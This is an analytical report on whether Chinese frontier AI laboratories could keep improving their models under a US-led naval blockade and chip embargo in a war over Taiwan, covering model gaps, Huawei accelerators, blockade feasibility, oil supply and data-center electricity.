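# Whether Chinese frontier AI could keep advancing under a wartime blockade

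## The question and the argument that Chinese AI would stall

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best in the world at the time. Companies in a handful of countries build such models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Chinese companies still depend on foreign suppliers for some of their chips, memory, chipmaking machines and chemicals, and many of those suppliers are in countries allied to the United States. A war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, could threaten all of these supplies at once. Washington and its allies might stop tankers bound for China, end sales of chips and chipmaking supplies, and shut Chinese firms out of the data centers they rent abroad. Chinese laboratories might then stall,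 continue more slowly, or withstand the blockade because the state gave them priority.

### Where Chinese laboratories stand

In early December 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Moonshot, a start-up, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The model has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Moonshot has since published these parameters, also called weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, followed in November with Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba kept its weights private, unlike those of its earlier flagships, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba's coding results, reported in Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils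 New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), put Qwen4-Max above both K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic. DeepSeek, the third laboratory that matters here, had one of the leading models with published weights in late October, V4.1 Flash, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the release of the weights and the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. After that, the lag grows by one day for each day that a laboratory releases nothing. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the American model that it matched, when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in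 those 29 days.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models from all countries trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can finish. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports a general belief that the American lead is months rather than years, but adds that its true size is hard to assess. One reason is that all these comparisons use released models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

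The measured gap also depends on the test. On October 24, Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. Three days later, the firm released a new version of the index, 60 percent of which is based on private questions or withheld answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new version and K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The Chinese models may have been fitted too closely to the public questions, but the new index also tests different skills, which may also explain part of the change.

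The gap in cyberattack skills was wider in July, when British and American government testers assessed the older Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests gave a model a known software flaw and measured whether it could build a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. K3.1 Pro is a good deal stronger at security work than K3 was then. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability, but it is probably too low for some specific skills.

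### What a frontier model takes

AI computations run on accelerators, which are chips built for that purpose, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chances of catching Nvidia describes an accelerator's two main parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the logic die to supply it with data quickly. A fast logic die with slow memory is idle much of the time, so a country that can make only one of these parts has a problem.

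To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by that of one Nvidia H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reaches roughly half the speed of an H100, so 2,000 of them count as about 1,000 H100e. This on-paper measure leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Epoch AI thinks it currently overstates the performance of Huawei's chips because of the software. CANN, Huawei's platform for programming its chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

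A model passes through three stages, and they make different demands on all this hardware:

- **Pre-training** is the first large training run, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. At the frontier it takes tens of thousands of accelerators working on a single calculation. Chips that are waiting for data from other chips do nothing useful, so connections and software matter as much as raw speed.
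- **Post-training** is the later refinement of the model, with chosen examples and with practice on tasks that someone can score. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July.
- **Inference** is the use of the finished model to answer requests. It splits into reading the request, which is heavy on arithmetic, and writing the answer, which is heavy on memory because the chips must read the model's weights again and again. Huawei sells a version of its newest chip with slower, easier-to-get memory for the reading half, and saves its scarce HBM for the version that suits the writing half.

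Accelerators and their cooling systems also need electricity at every stage. A developer needs people who can keep a huge cluster working, and money to pay for all of it. One company does not always have all of these. According to Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, DeepSeek has models but cannot buy the computing it needs, while Huawei has chips but no frontier laboratory to show what they can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly by 2027.

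### Three meanings of "keep advancing"

People who argue about whether Chinese AI would survive a blockade often mean different things by "survive". The weakest meaning is that China keeps its present models running. A stronger one is that its laboratories keep making each new model better than the last. The strongest is that China does not fall further behind the American frontier.

Suppose that Chinese laboratories are three months behind American ones when a war starts, and that the war cuts their rate of progress to half the American rate. A year later, they can still run their existing models, and their newest model is clearly better than any they had before the war, by about six months' worth of American progress. But they are now nine months behind, and after a second year they would be fifteen months behind. China could therefore keep running and improving its models without keeping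 up with the United States. If the war slowed American laboratories by the same proportion, the difference in ability would not grow.

Chinese AI could also advance in one of the first two senses but not the other. A government short of chips could cut off most of the public's access to AI and use the freed accelerators for a training run, so models would improve while fewer people used them. Or it could stop research and keep old models running for factories, offices and the army.

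So far, the evidence that Chinese chips can do the work is stronger for inference than for training. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips for real customers, and that in December it published the software it uses to do so. DeepSeek says its own operations have validated the Ascend chips for inference at the highest standard, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with the far more complex work of training, even as Huawei chips were used to refine a DeepSeek model.

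### The war in question

The answer depends heavily on the kind of war. The war considered here lasts from some months to several years, and the United States and its allies combine a distant blockade with a technology embargo. In a distant blockade, they stop ships bound for China at straits or on the high seas, far from its coast and out of reach of most Chinese forces. Under the embargo, supplier countries refuse to sell or service goods, which works whether or not any navy stops a ship. The blockade matters more for fuel, and the embargo matters more for chips, which are light enough to travel by air or in a suitcase.

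The case assumes no sustained bombing of Chinese power plants and chip factories, and dropping that assumption changes the answer. Shortages build up slowly, which gives a government time to ration, substitute and smuggle. Missiles could black out a data center or wreck a chip factory in a night, and most of the reasoning about stockpiles and domestic production would then no longer apply. Such a campaign would also mean sustained attacks on the home territory of a nuclear power, which is one reason to treat the blockade as a separate case.

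### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that Chinese AI would stall has seven premises, drawn from usually separate debates about navies, power grids, chipmaking, software and industrial policy.

1. **Imports can be cut for years.** The blockade and the embargo both have to hold, against smugglers and against neutral countries that would like to go on trading.
2. **Data centers would lose power.** China imports much of its oil and gas, and computers would compete with homes, factories and the armed forces for whatever energy was left.
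3. **The chips in hand would not last.** Accelerators fail with use, and the foreign makers would no longer replace or repair them.
4. **China cannot make enough new ones without foreign memory, chemicals and machines.** Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025 contained logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites.
5. **Chinese laboratories cannot train on domestic chips and software.** The trouble with training that Feng described would have to persist through the war.
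6. **Without more chips, models stop improving.** Laboratories have bought much of their progress with ever larger amounts of computing, and on this view there is no substitute.
7. **State direction and state money could not make up the loss.** The companies could hardly do it from their own income. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate.

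Nobody has to accept or reject the whole list, because each meaning of "keep advancing" calls on a different part of it.

China's present models would stop running only if imports stayed cut (1) and either the power failed (2) or the chips wore out (3) faster than China could make new ones (4). The state would also have to be unable to direct the remaining power and chips to the laboratories (7). These conditions are hard to meet together, because a government could keep a model running for its most important users on a small part of the chips that serve the public today. The conclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone can train on Huawei's chips (5) or on the link between chips and progress (6).

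If the present models did stop running, improvement would end too. Otherwise, the conclusion that models would stop improving requires the import cut (1), the failure of state help (7), and a shortage of useful new chips, either because China cannot make them (4) or because its laboratories cannot train on them (5). It depends most on premise 6, and Moonshot's recent record is some evidence against the strict form of that premise. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the American frontier at its release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Moonshot got from one to the other by post-training a model it already had. But post-training also uses plenty of computing, and nobody knows how many times a laboratory can improve a model this way before it needs a new base model.

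The claim that China would fall further behind the United States needs much weaker premises than the claim that it would stall. The import cut (1) still has to hold, but China need only add accelerators more slowly than the United States does (a weak form of premise 4), and extra computing need only speed up progress (a weak form of premise 6). China could fall further behind even if state support (7) helped considerably and the electricity supply held up.

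This version also assumes that American laboratories keep up their own pace, which is not one of the seven premises. A war over Taiwan would hurt them too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone has 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and OpenAI had TSMC manufacture its first in-house chip. China, by contrast, shows signs of planning for an AI industry without Taiwan's factories. Its regulators have been considering a proposal to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad. However, Epoch AI modeled a Taiwan shock and a break in trade, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate covers the whole economy, though, and a government can keep a few laboratories supplied even while its economy suffers badly.

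## Whether a distant blockade could be imposed and held

The first premise is that the United States and its allies could cut China's imports for years. Naval analysts have disputed this since at least 2008, almost always with oil in mind. Since April 2026, they have also been able to study the American blockade of Iran's ports.

### Blockades, quarantines and embargoes

- An **embargo** is a legal ban on trade with the target, which customs officers and courts enforce.
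- A **quarantine** is a limited operation to stop certain cargoes at sea, which a government presents as something short of war. President Kennedy chose the word in 1962, when the US Navy turned back offensive weapons bound for Cuba.
- A **close blockade** is a cordon of warships just off the enemy's coast that searches everything going in or out. Modern missiles make this very dangerous against a strong opponent.
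- A **distant blockade** does the same screening at far-off straits.

Calling a blockade by a milder name would probably not avert war. Collins and Murray (2008), in *No Oil for the Lamps of China?*, assumed that Beijing would treat a naval cutoff under any name as an act of war.

*Blockading China* (Glab, 2013) cites the US Navy's legal handbook, under which a navy at war may blockade an enemy's coast and stop every ship and aircraft that crosses the blockade line, whatever the cargo. The navy must announce the blockade, enforce it effectively and apply it to all countries alike, and it may not set out to starve civilians. But it may not blockade a neutral country's coast, and many ships in a distant strait are heading for neutral ports. For those ships, the navy has to rely on an older right to board neutral merchant ships, read their papers and seize contraband, meaning goods that would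 help the enemy's war effort.

The best places to stop tankers are narrow straits, but countries at war may not conduct operations in neutral waters. Glab concluded that Malaysia and Indonesia would have to support the blockade openly, which would make them parties to the war. The United States could manage without Malaysia by moving its ships 12 miles outside the strait, but hardly without Indonesia, whose islands offer blockade runners at least four routes. With a United Nations Security Council resolution, it could close those routes without Indonesia's consent, but China has a veto.

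### How the navy would stop a tanker

If Indonesia agreed, the blockaders could inspect tankers in the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Sumatra, which carries much of China's oil. Collins and Murray counted 52 tankers a day there and estimated that one warship could put teams aboard four of them in 24 hours, so boarding every tanker would take 13 warships. If the blockaders could check papers electronically, six warships might be enough. Adding reserves for repairs, losses and escort duty would raise the six to ten, plus two supply ships.

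Tankers could avoid Malacca by sailing through the Lombok or Sunda straits, or around Australia, which would delay deliveries by 4 to 16 days. Blockading each extra passage would take about three more warships. Collins and Murray estimate a minimum of 16 warships and four supply ships. By their own arithmetic, that covers Lombok and Sunda but not the route around Australia. It also excludes ships to relieve the first group or fight off a Chinese attack. The oil trade has also grown since they wrote, when China imported 3.3 million barrels of crude a day. Eyck Freymann, in a seminar at the Hoover Institution, put its seaborne imports at about 8 million.

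Once aboard, the team has to work out where the oil is going. A Chinese flag would show that it is bound for China, but in 2008 Chinese ships carried only about a tenth of the country's energy imports. For the rest, the team would read the bill of lading, a document that describes the cargo and its destination. Even an accurate bill may not show where the oil will end up, because traders resell some cargoes as many as 30 times during a voyage. Oil bound for South Korea at the strait may belong to a Chinese buyer a week later. Beijing could also pay shippers to forge their papers. One tanker may carry oil for several countries, so detaining it could also take oil from Singapore or South Korea.

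A navy that did find Chinese oil would need a harbor for the tanker and a crew to sail it. Many harbors are too shallow for a supertanker, and few naval sailors know how to operate one. Some captains would refuse to stop. The navy could disable their ships with gunfire, but Collins and Murray warned of the diplomatic consequences of firing on a Greek or Norwegian tanker, for example. They also thought Beijing could arrange for ten ships to refuse on the same day.

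Shippers could also land oil legally in a neighboring country and send it on to China in small coastal ships, and no force at Malacca could prevent this. To stop the coastal ships, the navy would need perhaps six warships close to each of China's three main groups of oil ports, within range of Chinese missiles. High insurance costs would deter some shipowners, but probably not enough of them. War-risk cover can cost 7.5 to 10 percent of a ship's value per trip, or roughly $5 to $6.50 a barrel for a $130 million tanker carrying 2 million barrels, which Beijing could afford.

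Advocates of a blockade have proposed ways to deal with these problems. Glab suggested an electronic version of the navicert, a certificate that Britain used in its blockades of Germany to screen cargoes at the port of loading. That would speed up inspections but would not prevent a later resale. *How a Massive Naval Blockade Could Bring China To Its Knees* (The National Interest, 2014) sets out the strategist Sean Mirski's plan for two rings of forces, and *Considering the Utility of Modern Blockade in a Protracted Conflict With China* (Krasnicki, 2024) explains how the rings would work. Surface ships in the outer ring would separate neutral trade from Chinese trade without sinking anything. Submarines and long-range aircraft in the inner ring would attack ships that went on to China anyway, so a shipowner who accepted a resale to China after inspection would be risking the ship. The plan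 addresses the resale problem, but it means sinking neutral merchant ships and using submarines that the navy would also want for fighting the Chinese fleet.

### Oil that arrives by land

Warships cannot stop trains and pipelines. Russia already sends China about 900,000 barrels a day by pipeline, according to Fein (2026), in *China Imports 70% of Its Oil*, who thinks that this could not rise by much. Collins (2026), in *China's Strait of Hormuz Oil Security and Escalation Playbook*, is more optimistic about what an emergency program could add:

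| Route | Extra oil, barrels a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan | 200,000–300,000 | about 30 days |
| Rail from Russia and Kazakhstan | 250,000, then perhaps 400,000 | 180 days, then a year |
| A new 1,000 km pipeline from Russia | perhaps 700,000–800,000 | about six months |

The pipeline estimate assumes wartime urgency. American crews built the Big Inch, a pipeline twice as long, in 350 days during the Second World War. If everything went well and Russia had the oil to spare, the three routes together would add 1.3 million to 1.5 million barrels a day within a year, a little under a fifth of what China imports by sea.

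Other land routes matter less. Krasnicki lists Myanmar, where an oil pipeline avoids Malacca. But tankers have to fill that pipeline at a port on the Bay of Bengal, and a navy could stop them in the Indian Ocean. Collins also considered trucking Iranian crude through the Pakistani port of Gwadar to refineries in Xinjiang, but expected only modest volumes.

Overland supplies therefore cannot replace sea shipments, but they can make China's oil last longer. Krasnicki, who favors a blockade, accepts an estimate that China could hold out for 21 months with stockpiles, rationing and overland supplies, and for as long as eight years if it built more pipelines to Russia.

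### The dispute over whether it would work

Mirski and T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer, think a blockade could win a war, but only under certain conditions. Mirski would use one only in a long conflict over vital interests, and he wants a "minimum coalition" of India, Japan and Russia. Without those three, he thinks, a blockade would spread the war across the region on terms that favored China. According to Krasnicki, Hammes doubts that stopping energy shipments would be enough, because a slowing economy needs less oil, so he would also stop China's exports.

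Mirski's own conditions now count against a blockade. In 2013, Glab argued that Russia would hold back from supplying China because 78 percent of its oil exports went to Europe, but Europe has since stopped buying most of that oil. By 2024, Krasnicki thought it safe to assume that Russia would sell China as much as it could unless a pro-Western government replaced Vladimir Putin's. Collins and Murray observed that no blockade of China had ever succeeded without Russian acquiescence.

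Collins and Murray accepted that a large navy could carry out a distant blockade at low to moderate risk, but they doubted that it would achieve anything. They expected it to take months or years to have its full effect, while neutral governments and businesses pressed harder every month for trade to resume. A decade later, Collins (2018), in *A Maritime Oil Blockade Against China*, concluded that even a militarily successful blockader could find its political and economic position untenable before the blockade achieved its aim.

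Freymann and his co-author Hugo Bromley go further and call the Malacca blockade a myth. They studied five distant blockades by Britain's Royal Navy between 1770 and 1945 and found that each one raised prices in the target country, so neutral traders earned more by evading it, and their governments defended them. US exports to Sweden rose from $2 million in the first two months of 1914 to $24 million in the same months of 1915, when Britain was blockading Germany, and much of the 1915 trade was really with Germany. In 1780 Russia, Denmark, Sweden and the Dutch Republic formed a league to protect neutral ships, and Britain had to let naval supplies through to its enemies.

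Krasnicki reads the First World War differently, stressing that Germany was badly short of fertilizer, meat and fats by 1916, and that diplomacy and American entry into the war eventually reduced the neutral trade. But Freymann and Bromley also say that Germany ran short of key goods once it was fighting the countries that had supplied them. On either account, a blockade of China would depend on whether China's main suppliers and neighbors joined in, and Russia almost certainly would not.

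The published estimates are weakest on the cost to allies. Collins and Murray describe higher shipping rates and oil prices for everyone in East Asia but do not total the costs. Fein cites a Bloomberg estimate that a war over Taiwan would cause more than $10 trillion in immediate economic damage, about a tenth of world output. That figure covers the whole war, and nobody has separated out the blockade's share.

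A newer school, represented by Fein, would target the Chinese military's fuel supply rather than trade in general. Fein would cut crude imports and destroy hydrocrackers, the refinery units that help turn crude into jet and naval fuel. He would also target the navy's 11 modern refueling ships and the few ports that can take the largest tankers. Militarily, this is a better plan than waiting for the economy to run down, since it avoids the resale problem and could work in weeks. But it means bombing the Chinese mainland. Collins and Murray considered a similar campaign and thought it could stop China from making liquid fuels for six months or more, with a serious danger of escalation, including nuclear escalation. Such a campaign would be part of a more violent war than the one considered here.

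### The blockade of Iran in 2026

The United States began stopping ships to and from Iranian ports on April 13, during its war with Iran. The operation used more than 15,000 troops, 200 aircraft and 20 warships, according to JNS's *CENTCOM enforces Iran port blockade at sea*. By June 18, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the operation, had counted more than 140 ships turned back and nine disabled. Vice President JD Vance announced that day that the navy had lifted the blockade under an agreement with Iran, according to AP's *US Navy has lifted blockade on Iranian ports as part of deal* (2026). The agreement collapsed, and the blockade resumed on July 14.

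The blockade of Iran was still in force in early December. By then the navy had turned back another 163 ships, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Hormuz* (2026). CENTCOM estimated in November that the blockade had kept Iran from exporting at least $30 billion of crude.

It is uncertain how much oil got through in the spring, because the two main tracking firms measure different things. TankerTrackers counts only tankers that cross the blockade line and do not come back with their oil. Argus Media reported in May that the firm had seen no successful crude exports by sea, compared with about 1.8 million barrels a day before the blockade. Vortexa, which counts all vessels carrying energy products, found that 88 had got past. Many had switched off the transponders that broadcast their position, according to Energy Connects' *Iran Tankers Go Dark to Sail Past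 US Blockade Laden With Crude*. American forces responded by pursuing ships farther out, and boarded one tanker east of Sri Lanka. In November CENTCOM warned ships against taking on Iranian cargo at sea.

Chinese buyers mostly went elsewhere. Iranian crude flows to China fell from 1.8 million barrels a day to about 160,000 in May, according to Bloomberg's *Iran's Oil Lifeline Faces 'Biggest Test Yet' as China Steps Back* (2026), though weak demand and American sanctions also contributed. When the blockade was off, Iran had trouble winning these customers back because China's independent refiners had found cheaper crude from Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, as AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026) reported. Offers of Iranian oil fell again in August and prices jumped, according to Liu and Chen's *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (2026).

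Beijing also did not seek a confrontation at sea in the first weeks. In April the Chinese-owned tanker Rich Starry approached the strait twice and turned back both times after American warnings. Collins listed naval escorts and armed guards among China's options, but thought restraint might serve China better while the United States paid for another long campaign in the Middle East.

The effect on Iran has been severe but slow. The Jerusalem Post cited Vortexa's estimate that about 90 million barrels of Iranian oil were already outside the blockade, and an analyst expected payments for such oil to keep arriving until October. Iranian consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in Semblen's *US naval blockade of Iran, Iranian response*, though the war and sanctions would have raised prices anyway. After a total of about seven months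 of blockade, Iran's leaders were still promising to break it.

This is good evidence that the US Navy can shut down most of a country's seaborne oil trade for months, and that neutral shipowners usually obey a warship. It is weaker evidence about China, because all of Iran's ports on the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman lie along one stretch of coast, where a navy can see which ships have called at them. Since July the US Navy has turned back little more than one ship a day, while 52 tankers a day passed through Malacca even in 2008. The force used against Iran was also larger than Collins and Murray's minimum for China, which suggests that their minimum was too low.

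Another difference is that Iran was mainly trying to sell oil, and its customers could buy elsewhere. China would be buying, and it would offer every seller in the world a higher price. Freymann and Bromley rejected the blockade of Iraq from 1990 to 2003 as a model for Malacca partly for this reason and partly because Iraq was not a great power. Both objections also apply to using Iran as a model.

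### Why chips are different from oil

China imports 8 million barrels of oil a day by sea, weighing about 1.1 million tonnes. A large cargo jet carries about 100 tonnes, so flying in the same amount would take some 11,000 flights a day. Oil therefore has to come by tanker, pipeline or train, and blockading forces can at least find the tankers.

Accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and photoresist, by contrast, can all fly to China from Central Asia or Russia without crossing any sea. A server with eight Nvidia H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so one cargo jet could carry roughly 6,000 of these chips, less an allowance for packaging. A stack of high-bandwidth memory is about the size of a fingernail. Chip factories use photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that carries the printed pattern on a wafer, in small amounts compared with fuel. A blockading power can legally stop aircraft too, but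 it cannot board a plane in flight. It can only order the plane to land or shoot it down, and few governments would shoot down a neutral cargo jet over a shipment of servers.

The Iranian case hints at this problem. On November 7, almost four months after the blockade resumed, CENTCOM set up Task Force Iron Gate to stop weapons, sanctioned goods and dual-use technology (civilian goods with military uses) from moving across Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea. According to Israel National News' *US CENTCOM* (2026), its 20 members work with other government agencies from a headquarters in Florida. They have published no results yet, but the work requires investigators and customs officers rather than sailors.

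An embargo by the supplier countries therefore matters more to Chinese AI than the number of warships at Malacca. Freymann and Bromley found that embargoes could be extremely effective in the early twentieth century, when a few states and empires controlled most of the world's key commodities. That history is more encouraging to the American side on AI supplies than on oil, which now has many sellers. Very few suppliers make the most advanced chips, memory and photoresist, and most of them are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their defense. If they stopped selling, China could not solve the problem by offering a neutral country more money, because that country would have none of its own to sell.

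A neutral country could still resell what it had bought for itself, as Sweden did in 1915, and smugglers already move some chips past peacetime controls. A trading company can hide a few hundred accelerators in a warehouse, but the tens of thousands needed for a frontier training run are harder to hide, since the manufacturer can ask why a small country is ordering more chips than its data centers could power. Smuggled chipmaking equipment has the further drawback of coming without the manufacturer's engineers.

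## Energy imports and the power supply of data centers

The argument's second premise is that a blockade would leave Chinese data centers short of electricity. Chinese power stations burn almost no oil, which is used mainly to fuel vehicles. The worry is still understandable, because China is the world's largest oil importer and most of its oil comes by tanker.

### What China imports and what it uses for electricity

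China imported a record 11.6 million barrels of crude a day in 2025 (Troderman, *China’s crude oil imports fell in the second quarter*, 2026). Its own wells produced about 4.3 million a day in August 2026 (Russell, *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, 2026), so imports normally supply nearly three-quarters of its crude. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 11.5 million barrels a day arriving by sea in February 2026 (EconoTimes, *China’s Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day*, 2026), well above the 8 million that Freymann cited. By the IEA's count, the extra pipelines and trains that Collins proposed would replace about an eighth of the seaborne oil, rather than nearly a fifth.

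China depends less on imports for gas, and much less for coal:

| Fuel | Share imported | How the imports arrive | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | nearly three-quarters | about nine-tenths by sea | vehicles, ships, aircraft, chemicals |
| Gas | about two-fifths | somewhat more than half by sea, as liquefied natural gas (LNG) | factories, heating and cooking; less than a fifth goes to power stations |
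| Coal | about a tenth | mostly by sea, the rest from Mongolia and Russia | power stations, steel, cement, chemicals |

Chinese mines produced 3.97 billion tons of coal in the first ten months of 2025, or about 13 million tons a day, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in October 2025* (2025). China imports roughly half a billion tons a year.

Coal generated a little under 60 percent of China's electricity in 2024. Hydropower supplied about 13 percent, wind 10 percent, solar 8 percent and nuclear power between 4 and 5 percent. Gas supplied about 3 percent, and oil far less than 1 percent. Reactors run largely on imported uranium, but a load of fuel lasts a year or more, and Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer, shares a border with China.

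Coal still generates most of China's electricity. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reported that sources other than fossil fuels made up more than 60 percent of the country's generating capacity, but capacity is the most a plant can produce, and a solar farm produces nothing at night.

### What happened when the Strait of Hormuz closed

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked the country on February 28, 2026. Downs reports in *Implications of the Conflict in the Middle East for China's Energy Security* that half of China's oil imports and nearly a third of its LNG imports normally pass through the strait. The closure therefore tested how China copes with losing much of its imported fuel.

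In May, Collins predicted that Chinese refiners would have to start cutting production around mid-July to protect their stocks. He estimated that Gulf producers and Russia had together lost about 9 million barrels a day of oil exports. Assuming that China would have bought about half of that, he put its shortfall at 4 to 5 million barrels a day. China had about 1.4 billion barrels in storage, nominally enough to replace all its imports for 120 days. But refineries need a minimum stock to keep operating, so he thought only 60 to 90 days' worth was usable.

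China's oil imports in the second quarter of 2026 were 3.5 million barrels a day, or 30 percent, lower than a year earlier, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports*. Yet China withdrew only about 33 million barrels from its reserves over the quarter, less than 3 percent of the stockpile. It went from adding 1.57 million barrels a day to storage in the second quarter of 2025 to withdrawing 363,000 a day a year later, and this change accounts for more than half of the fall in imports. Collins had measured the shortfall against what China would otherwise have bought, and a good part of those purchases would have gone into storage.

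Refineries accounted for the rest of the drop. They processed 12.8 million barrels a day in the second quarter, 1.6 million fewer than a year before, and their June volume was the lowest since early 2020. The government restricted fuel exports, which fell about 60 percent, and let pump prices rise less than they would have under its own formula. Official data imply that gasoline use fell 5 percent and diesel use 13 percent, though weak construction and a shift to electric and natural gas trucks also reduced diesel use.

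The Center on Global Energy Policy concluded that China had apparently managed all this without a meaningful decline in economic activity. But The Asia Group, a consultancy, described higher energy and food costs and layoffs in towns that depend on refineries. As of September 9, almost two months after Collins's date, China still had 1.23 billion barrels in onshore tanks, according to Russell. Imports recovered to 9.88 million barrels a day in October, the most since March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s October Crude Oil Imports Rise to Highest Level Since March* (2026).

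The Center's analysis covers pump prices but not electricity prices. The best evidence on electricity is a forecast that China's power industry association published on July 14, four and a half months into the crisis. According to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), the association expected electricity use to grow by 5 to 6 percent in 2026, with supply meeting demand overall but running tight in some regions in summer. The association would be unlikely to predict faster growth than the 5 percent of 2025 if the industry feared a fuel shortage.

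A wartime blockade would be much harder to withstand, because in 2026 China could still buy oil from Brazil, West Africa and Russia. Even in June, about 6 million barrels a day came by sea. If all seaborne imports stopped while domestic wells and the Russian pipeline kept running, China would be short about 7.5 million barrels a day at the second quarter's reduced refining rate. September's stocks would cover that shortfall for about 160 days if all of the oil were usable, or for 80 to 120 days if Collins is right about the usable share.

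Rationing would stretch this considerably. Collins notes that the United States cut gasoline use on its roads by 32 percent between 1941 and 1944, and he estimates what several other measures might save or add in China:

- Moving a tenth of truck freight to the railways would save 200,000 to 300,000 barrels of diesel a day.
- Restricting civilian flights would save 200,000 to 250,000 barrels of jet fuel a day, and China's electric high-speed trains could carry many of the passengers.
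- Pumping harder at the main domestic oil fields would add perhaps 200,000 barrels a day after about three months.
- Blending more methanol made from Chinese coal into gasoline could replace a tenth of the gasoline that comes from crude, at the expense of the chemical industry.

Even so, a total cutoff lasting a year would cause severe shortages of transport fuel. These would affect drivers, airlines, farmers and the armed forces long before they affected data centers.

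### How much electricity the accelerators need

The best-studied large AI site in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the northern region of Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power use from satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much computing equipment it can support. Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the equipment was running, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and the colored ghost images that turning fans leave in satellite photographs.

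Four buildings on the campus had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, and three were operating by August. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that servers fill about 76 percent of the racks and estimates the current computing load at 170 MW. That supports about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal about 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI expected the fourth building to start up by late December, and projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028.

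These figures give a rough estimate for the whole country. China has about 1.8 million H100e on its own soil, a total that rests on the count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. If all of it used electricity at Horinger's rate:

- 170 MW divided by 81,000 is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e.
- 1.8 million H100e at 2.1 kilowatts each need 3.8 gigawatts (GW).
- 3.8 GW running all year uses 33 terawatt-hours (TWh).
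- China used 10,368 TWh in 2025, so the accelerators would take 0.32 percent.

If cooling and electrical losses added another 30 percent, the total would be about 43 TWh, or 0.4 percent. China's electricity use grew by more than ten times that amount in 2025.

Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger. If the site has only 36,000 and still uses 170 MW, each H100e needs 4.7 kilowatts, and the national electricity total rises to about 75 TWh before cooling. That is still only 0.7 percent of China's electricity consumption. Nvidia's chips do more arithmetic per unit of electricity than Huawei's, so any Nvidia chips in China's stock would lower the estimate.

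China's data centers as a whole use several times as much power, because most of them store files, run websites and process payments. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 sites and found over 24 GW of capacity. The accelerators' 3.8 GW would be about a sixth of that. If every site ran at full load all year, data centers would use about 210 TWh, or 2 percent of the national total. Actual use must be lower, because the paper also reports high vacancy rates.

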